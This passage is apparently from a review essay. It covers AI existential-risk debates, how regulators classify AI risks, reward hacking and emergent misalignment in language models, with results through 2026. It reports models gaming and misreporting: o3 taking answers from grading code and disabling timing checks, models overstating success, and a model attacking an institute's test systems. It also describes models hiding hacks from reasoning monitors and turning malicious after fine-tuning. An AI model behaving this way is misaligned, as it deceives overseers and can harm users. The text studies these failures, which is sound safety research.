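Most participants in this dispute assumed that present harms and an existential catastrophe were different things. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already questioned that assumption in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), arguing that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh built on this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) to describe a second route to catastrophe.

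The familiar kind of risk, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

A city's electricity supply works in a similar way. A city with three spare power stations can lose one in a storm without a blackout. If it loses one every year and replaces none, an ordinary storm is enough to cause a blackout by the fourth year. An investigator who looked only at that storm would miss most of the cause, which was the failure to replace the lost stations.

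Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes others harder to solve. For instance, when citizens resist surveillance, governments increase it, and democratic institutions weaken.

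The scenario describes how a collapse could happen, but it can't establish how likely one is. That depends on whether damage builds up faster than societies repair it, and they have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility keeps growing overall.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the critics of 2023 were working on existential risk whether they meant to or not. But this connects small and large harms differently from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which traces small and large accidents to the same causes. In Kasirzadeh's account, the small harms cause the large one, and many of them, such as propaganda and mass unemployment, are misuse or structural harms rather than accidents. Eliminating reward hacking would therefore leave most of the 2040 scenario intact.

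### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that gradual harms deserve more attention but doubted that these harms would end civilization. They expect AI to spread through society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people and institutions still in control of it. They therefore think bias, inequality, job losses and the concentration of power matter much more than a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

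They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because they think the risk of a misaligned superintelligence may turn out to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation will show that it was never there. This was also their reply to arguments like Price's. Estimates of AI risk aren't based on a record of similar events and vary enormously from person to person, so they think governments shouldn't use them in calculations. Hoes and Gilardi mention one such estimate, from a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction.

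Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that small accidents foreshadow large ones. They knew about the boat that circled for points, but they thought that agents trained like it to maximize a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Any organization tries a system on less important decisions before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that steals paper clips when sent to buy them as fast as possible will not be sent again.

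Organizations usually give a machine small tasks before trusting it with larger ones, and this would catch many faulty objectives. It works less well against a system that behaves on the early tasks because it expects better opportunities later, like the robot that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for lies, and that ordinary security limits the damage if they miss something. But the argument assumes that a system does little harm until somebody decides to trust it, whereas the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models happened during a test.

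They also thought the market would help, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compared, became the most successful, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Uber's failure suggests that poor safety can be expensive, but it came after a pedestrian had died, so the market was also responding to an accident.

Their main advice to governments was to build resilience, which means preparing to limit and recover from many kinds of harm instead of trying to prevent one kind in advance. Some of the measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger computer security and more technical experts in government, would help whichever view of AI is right. People who fear superintelligence could support all of these.

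The two views conflict over who should have powerful models. Someone who expects a superintelligence may want licenses for developers and a ban on publishing models for anyone to download, so that governments have only a few companies to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose these measures because they concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaw if most products depend on one model. They would rather have many competing models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They doubt that compromise can resolve this conflict. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* to consider why governments had been reluctant to pay for resilience.

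### How reports and laws sort the risks

Governments had to classify the risks while the argument continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much like the older division into misuse, accidents and structure. It counts both unreliable products and loss of control over AI as malfunctions. Grouping them this way does not show that they have the same cause, and the same is true of the 2016 definition of an accident.

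The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of failure, under separate rules. It regulates many systems by their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as a source of systemic risk. When the law was a draft, Sætra and Danaher thought sorting AI by area of use was sensible for infrastructure but not enough to capture every risk. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a whole field like insurance can't be "high-risk", because the tasks within it range from deciding claims to reading scanned forms.

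In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill aimed at severe harm, but the governor vetoed it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the dispute over the bill brought together many of the people who doubted catastrophic risk. In 2025 the state passed a lighter law, SB 53, which concerns only catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

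| | An unreliable hiring tool | A model that escapes its developer's control | Slow damage to public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| EU AI Act | High-risk use | Systemic risk of a general-purpose model | Covered in part |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered if the possible harm is large enough | Not covered |

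The words "single incident" exclude nearly everything in Kasirzadeh's second category. The law's narrowness doesn't prove Hanna and Bender's complaint about misdirected attention, because California deals with discrimination in hiring through other rules. Legislators elsewhere were also still interested in ordinary harms. Narayanan and Kapoor counted about 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone. Dozens of them passed, though nobody knows how many bills would have been introduced without the warnings about extinction.

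By late 2026, a more practical question was whether either kind of law would make companies report what had gone wrong. After the July break-in, the legal research institute LawAI examined the European rules in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It found that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. It also found that the European duty to report them has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators read the law with its purpose in mind.

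## 2025 and 2026: reward hacking in deployed language models

Companies use scores to train chatbots, much as OpenAI's researchers did with the boat-racing agent. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, then learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers.

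For conversation, the grader is usually a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For programming and mathematics, it may be an automatic test, such as a check that code gives the right output. Both are imperfect proxies, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, and code can pass every test without doing what the user needs.

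### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize a reward model increasingly hard. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on about 90,000 comparisons to predict which answers the large model would score higher.

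The researchers used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and they keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they use the proxy's scores to update the model itself.

They compared the result with the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. If π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the chance after optimization, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the optimized model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimized model always gives one answer that the starting model gave an eighth of the time, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1.

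Gao and colleagues took the square root of the KL divergence as their distance d. They set the starting model's average reward at zero and found that the true reward R followed these curves:

- **Best of n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is the early benefit of optimizing and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the reward.

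With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, the best-of-n curve is R = 2d − 0.5d². Its slope is 2 − d, so the reward peaks at d = 2. In general the peak is at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be used to find n, the number of answers, at each distance.

| Distance d | Number of answers to pick from | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | About 6 | 1.5 |
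| 2 | About 150 | 2 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

This follows the same pattern as office cleanliness in the bleach example. Picking the highest-scoring of six answers helps because the proxy usually scores good answers above bad ones. Among 24 million answers, the proxy will badly overrate some, and picking the highest score selects one of those.

The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, with its peak where log d = α/β − 1. It can't be right when d is very close to zero, because its slope becomes infinite there. The same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods, so a developer can't use distance to decide which method is safer.

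Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They also found that more comparisons led to a higher true reward and a smaller decline. When they replaced the model writing the answers with one five times as large, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger agents often did worse on the true reward.

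*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But a company training a chatbot has no true reward to plot, so it can't simply look up the curve's peak. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still addressed the question of how far developers should optimize given the number of human comparisons they have.

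### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

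OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report testing each change separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

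The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before the release, but none of them measured flattery. The company had also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so this one was badly suited to catching a model that people liked for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

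The episode fits both the 2016 account of a bad proxy and Raji and Dobbe's objection that accidents come from how companies test and supervise their systems. The repair took only days because the flattery was blatant and the old version was still available. A subtler bias toward agreement might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Models that cheat on tests

A model may be able to tamper with the automatic test that scores it. METR, an independent organization that measures what AI systems can do, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 did this on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the right answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer inside the software and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The program also disabled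 a step that the software needed to time it properly.

The rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. METR suggested that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which might have made the program easier to bypass and led the model to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. These figures are for an early version of o3, and METR thought it might have missed many cases of cheating.

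Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR asked it 10 times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably said that its cheating was what users wanted. People attempting METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating this way.

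METR's tests didn't give o3 any reward for a high score. METR inferred that the model had learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned rewards, and then did the same on similar tasks. This could also happen at work if a user's request resembles a training exercise. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites the research group Transluce's study of real coding sessions. Transluce found models overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts to be severe cases.

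METR tested on one task whether telling o3 not to cheat would stop it, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 70% when told not to reward hack. The rate was 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, but the rise from 80% amounts to only three attempts and may be due to chance.

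Instructions worked better in a larger study by the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test.

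The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported similar behavior in July 2026. In its tests, models look for hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, under rules that clearly forbid certain methods. The institute ran the tests 475 times on each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

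In the worst case AISI described, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Hacking tests reward ingenuity, so a model might reasonably be unsure which tricks are allowed, but that uncertainty doesn't excuse this attempt.

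Comparing rates of reward hacking between studies can be misleading. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, searched records of its past tests and found models looking up solutions and gaming graders. Kouremetis reports CAISI's rate on one hacking benchmark as 0.3% of the records, about a hundredth of the starting rate in his own study. The two studies used different models, instructions and detection methods, any of which could explain part of the gap.

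It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more often. AISI found no such trend in its tests. Rogero lists two benchmarks on which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had an exception for one company's models, and a third on which they cheated less. He argues that the cheating has nonetheless become more sophisticated. A stronger model with the same inclination to cheat can find more ways to do it, so the danger can grow even if the rate of cheating doesn't.

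### Why the problem persists

By 2026 developers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April of that year, explain its survival with what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, z, such as truth, tone and safety. A grader compresses these into one score:

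e = C(z)

Many different answers get the same score. For example, a grader that checks only the final line of a proof gives full marks to both a valid argument and an invented one that reaches the right result.

Wang and colleagues add that two forces keep models exploiting the blind spots that compression creates. First, training optimizes strongly for high scores, and exploiting a blind spot is often easier than doing the task. Second, models and graders adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training and may settle on errors that neither corrects. If the grader is another AI model, its own biases also affect the score.

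The survey sorts the resulting tricks by what the model exploits.

| What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that graders like | GPT-4o's flattery |
| Work that the grader doesn't check | An invented proof with the right final line |
| The grader's own weaknesses | An answer tailored to the biases of an AI judge |
| The tools and files around the task | o3 taking the answer from the scoring software |

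Closing a loophole seldom ends the problem, because the repaired score still leaves something out. Flattery and tampering with tests can both follow from rewarding a score that omits what people care about, which gives some support to the claim that one feature of training causes many failures. But school exams also reduce knowledge to a number, and most students don't steal the answers, so we can't predict how much cheating there will be, or how bad it will get, just from knowing that a score leaves things out.

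Wang and colleagues also expect reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable, but the test results on this are mixed. The cases of flattery and cheating don't test their other prediction, that a harmless shortcut will grow into a massive failure on real tasks.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model might cheat from habit or because of what it believes its grader rewards. The difference matters because a model that follows the grader can behave perfectly wherever a good grader is evaluating it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two causes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI.

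Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers used training to instill these beliefs because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may suspect a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model loyal to its developers should do what the leadership prefers, while a reward-seeker should do whatever the grader rewards.

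The researchers ran this on versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader both times. Even when it behaved well, it was in a sense disobeying the leadership, who wanted the task finished in the last column's documents. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mostly made it honest when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded.

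These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product people used. They do show that a preference for the grader grew during ordinary capability training. OpenAI has reported a related increase in "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight that goes beyond the task at hand. It considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for getting around safeguards. *Why do models task game* found that the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated more or less depending on what it believed about oversight and how capable the grader was.

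Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning one way to cheat may therefore change how a model responds to graders in general.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

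Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and METR found that reading it was a good way to catch o3 cheating. One possible remedy is to penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in *CoT Monitoring* the year before Google's result, by making a monitor of the reasoning part of the reward. This improved behavior under light optimization, but models under stronger pressure learned to hide what they were doing.

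Google ran into the same problem by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model made without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

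Suppose a reviewer catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others. Out of 100 shortcuts at the start, the reviewer misses about 11. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the reviewer would miss about 46 out of 126 at the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. But the penalty was tested in only one small run, and at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

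Google's result weakens the case for using one remedy against both small and large failures. A penalty that misses some cases may still be worth having for small failures, because users will notice broken code and complain. But to catch a large failure, developers may depend on reading the model's reasoning to learn of a plan before the model acts on it. If they have used the penalty to reduce minor cheating, they may have taught the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning. The penalty would then have damaged a defense against large failures, which is worse than not helping against them.

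Other remedies avoid this drawback. METR, for example, suggested using a monitor to find cheating and then fixing the flaw in the test, without penalizing the model. This removes the reward for the trick without rewarding the model for concealing its reasoning. But someone has to recognize the trick first, which gets harder as models attempt work that people can't easily check.

In December 2026, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating stopped, people would need to look more carefully to see whether it was really gone. To find out, researchers need to know what in training lowered the rate of cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, also from December 2026, introduced a method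 for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

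## 2024 to 2026: experiments on whether minor cheating spreads to serious misconduct

The cheating in METR's tests did little damage by itself. When a model fakes a benchmark result, somebody has to run the test again. The larger worry is that a model that learns to fake results also becomes more likely to lie, sabotage its users' work or hurt people. This is the strongest version of the claim that small and large accidents share causes. In 2024 researchers began testing it by training language models to cheat in minor ways and then giving them the chance to do something worse.

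### Why one trick might lead to others

The boat-racing agent couldn't have used its trick on other tasks, because its network had learned only boat racing. But a language model uses the same network, with its billions of adjustable numbers, to write programs, give medical advice and make small talk. When training rewards an answer, it adjusts those numbers to make that answer more likely, which also changes other answers.

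How far the change spreads depends on what the training strengthened. Suppose a model gets full marks for a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. Training may strengthen only that trick, which wouldn't help the model with a different task, such as writing an email. It may also strengthen a habit of looking for what a grader fails to check, as Ngo and colleagues had suggested, which would help the model cheat at many other tasks. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a model with this habit as treating its evaluator as separate from the task and looking for ways to satisfy the evaluator that are easier than doing the task.

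The effect could be even broader. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people and can imitate any of them. A cheating answer is more typical of a dishonest author than an honest one, so rewarding it might make the model write more like a dishonest author on every subject, even where there is no grader to fool.

Experiments can distinguish between three things a model might learn from minor cheating. If it learned only one trick, it should behave normally on new tasks. If it learned to reason about graders, it should cheat on new tasks but stay pleasant in conversation. If it learned to write like a dishonest person, its conversation should get worse too.

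### From flattery to other kinds of cheating

The first experiment of this kind on language models, in 2024, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old. The researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest or unhelpful. Four sets were for training and contained cheating that people had already seen in real models. In one, a language researcher who is optimistic about the field asks whether the model agrees that the field will do good, and the model scores by agreeing. The other four were for testing and offered different and more serious opportunities to cheat, such as choosing code that passes a test over code that is correct.

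The researchers used a training method called expert iteration, in which the model learns from its own answers and never sees an outside example of cheating. In each round, the model answered 100 questions from each training set five times each, reasoning privately in writing before each answer. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its highest-scoring answer to each question. They ran 15 rounds.

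Selection of this kind can quickly make a rare habit common. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers and the evaluator always prefers an answer that involves cheating. The chance that at least one of five answers involves cheating is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so about 41% of the examples in the next round show cheating. If the model then cheats at that rate, about 93% of the examples in the following round show it.

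After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo cheated 2.6 times as often, on average, on the four sets of questions it had never seen. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on questions about handling email to 19 points on questions about code. In its private reasoning, the model also considered more often what the user believed and how someone would judge its answer, as one would expect if training had strengthened reasoning about graders. The researchers didn't test whether that reasoning caused the extra cheating.

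In another experiment, the researchers trained some copies of the model on written examples of cheating and others on honest answers to the same kinds of questions. The copies trained on cheating later cheated 1.3 to 2 times as often as the best comparison model. But in most settings, the honest examples also increased cheating. The researchers suggested that any further training can weaken a model's safeguards, or that practice simply taught the model how to answer questions in this style. An experiment that compares the trained model only with the original will therefore tend to exaggerate how much the cheating itself spread.

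They also trained a copy on flattering answers alone. It scored higher on most of the other sets, but not on the questions about code or email, which resembled flattery least.

This is fair evidence that one kind of cheating can encourage another. It is weaker evidence about serious misconduct, because the model only had to pick a letter. Cheating was also rewarded on at least half of the training questions, far more than in most real training. The researchers had retrained the model before the main experiment to reason privately and to be more compliant, so it started with weaker safeguards than the version the public used.

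### From minor harm to serious harm

In December 2025 a group that included some of the same researchers published a larger test, which varied how much harm the cheating did. OpenAI's o3 wrote 8,993 tasks for it. Each task gives a model a job, a list of commands it can use and a full account of how its reward will be calculated. It also makes clear that cheating is unethical and forbidden. The model replies once, with the commands to run, and a short program written for that task checks whether the model cheated.

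In one task, the model pilots a fire brigade's drone through a burned warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot the camera records. The drone also carries a small torch, so the model can earn more points by starting new fires. Across the tasks, the possible misconduct ranges from sending an unauthorized notification to a few phone users, to forging an eviction notice, to the worst harms, such as murder.

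The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks from the mild end. It learned to imitate one high-scoring answer per task, which involved cheating wherever that raised the score. They then tested it on tasks from the severe end. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 cheated successfully on 28% of the serious-harm tasks where cheating could raise the score. Afterward, it did so on 78%.

Because a model had written the tasks, the researchers hired people to check 50 of them. Of the 25 in which cheating was supposed to give an advantage, 22 (88%) worked as intended. Faults in the other 12% couldn't account for a rise of 50 percentage points. The checkers also found a smaller gap in harm than planned. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the tasks meant to be very minor an average of 2.2 and those meant to be very serious an average of 4.1. The researchers therefore described their result as a spread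 from minor to serious harm, without the word "very".

In other tasks, the model had nothing to gain by cheating. A model that had turned bad in general would misbehave on these too, while one that had learned to pursue reward would do them honestly. The researchers saw the second pattern and concluded that general bad character was unlikely to explain everything. This conclusion is less certain than the main result because people checked 25 of these tasks and found that only 16 worked properly.

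The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also cheated more after training, but its cheating rose less than GPT-4.1's. The problem could grow with capability if other models show the same difference, but two models can't establish a trend. Training on tasks without oversight also made GPT-4.1 cheat noticeably more on tasks with oversight, but it didn't have this effect on the smaller model.

The jump from 28% to 78% may have a narrower explanation than a growing preference for harm. All the tasks had the same layout, so GPT-4.1 may have learned to answer any prompt that looked like them with the highest-scoring list of commands, whatever the consequences. That would still be a failure, because the harm didn't stop it, but it would tell us little about a long job in which nobody spells out the reward. The main comparison was also with GPT-4.1 before training, which doesn't isolate the effect of the cheating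 examples, because the 2024 experiment had shown that even honest examples can increase cheating.

Role-play is another possible explanation. In these tasks, the model is told that it is in training, given a detailed description of the scoring and shown an obvious way to cheat. In fiction, a detail introduced this prominently usually matters later, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction may cheat because that is how the story would continue.

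The researchers also gave the serious-harm tasks to models they had not trained. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating could help. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on fewer than 10%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The wide range in rates shows that a company's ordinary training can affect cheating as much as the researchers' fine-tuning did.

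Some of the difference may come from how the models interpreted the tasks. In small samples of their written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the task as a test of its alignment in 10 of 15 cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 8 of 15. Claude tended to stress behaving ethically, while Gemini often reasoned that simulated harm didn't matter and that the goal was to maximize reward. A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore look better or worse than it would be in real use.

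### Insecure code and bad character

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a more surprising kind of spread, which they found by accident. They fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the training concerned ethics, people or politics. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, however, the models sometimes gave malicious answers, including dangerous advice and assertions that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and Nature published the work in 2026.

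According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Chinese model built for programming. In control experiments, models did not turn malicious when they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes, such as a teacher wanting an example of a flaw. Writing flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change. It also seemed to matter that the assistant added flaws the user hadn't asked for.

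OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of bad advice made the model misbehave more broadly, while the matching sets of good advice didn't. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from the model trained on bad car advice. When a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o lists freelance work first, while the retrained model lists robbing a bank first.

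OpenAI's explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would give the answers in its training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 1% chance that it is writing as a malicious character and a 99% chance that it is writing as a careful assistant. A malicious character supplies flawed code half the time, and a careful assistant does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the chance of the malicious character to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters are equally likely to supply it, and the chance stays at 1%. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it fits both the effect and the educational control.

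The researchers looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. They searched about 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training. One that stood out responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

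They then changed the feature directly, which is better evidence than a correlation. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned copies, malicious answers became rarer, though the reduction was more complete in some copies than in others. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some retrained reasoning models.

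The training may remove a good influence as well as add a bad one, the toxic character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features became weaker in the misaligned models, and that strengthening some of them again restored good behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar persona features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

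The OpenAI team also measured how much bad training data it takes to make a model misbehave. With health advice, the model began to misbehave when 25% of the examples were wrong. With code, it took 75%, and the effect was mild. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers still looked fine. A developer who monitored the feature might notice a problem that testing the answers would miss.

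A copy of GPT-4o corrupted by training on insecure code gave almost no malicious answers after further training on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on a similar amount of good health advice instead left 0.5% of answers malicious. On a broader set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behavior remained slightly more common than before the corruption, and the copy repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Retraining on a different subject may suppress the spread of bad behavior while leaving much of the original fault in place.

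### Doubts about the effect

Some attempts to repeat the insecure-code experiment failed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code produced the effect only in versions built for programming. Even those versions don't always show it. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the models in which the effect had been strongest, answered everything with code after the training. Several larger groups have reproduced the effect in other models, but this one person's attempt shows that the result can depend heavily on details of the training.

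The results also depend heavily on how misalignment is measured. Most studies use a second language model to judge whether each answer is misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two laboratories could therefore report a threefold difference between models that behaved identically. Many studies also gave the judge instructions that mentioned a concern about harm, which may have biased its verdicts, and some asked the models fewer than ten questions.

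Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on two kinds of odd but harmless material. The judges rated 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 4.5% after training on toilet humor. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned bad character from bad conduct, because any strange training might produce it. Training on bad advice can have a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite work in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

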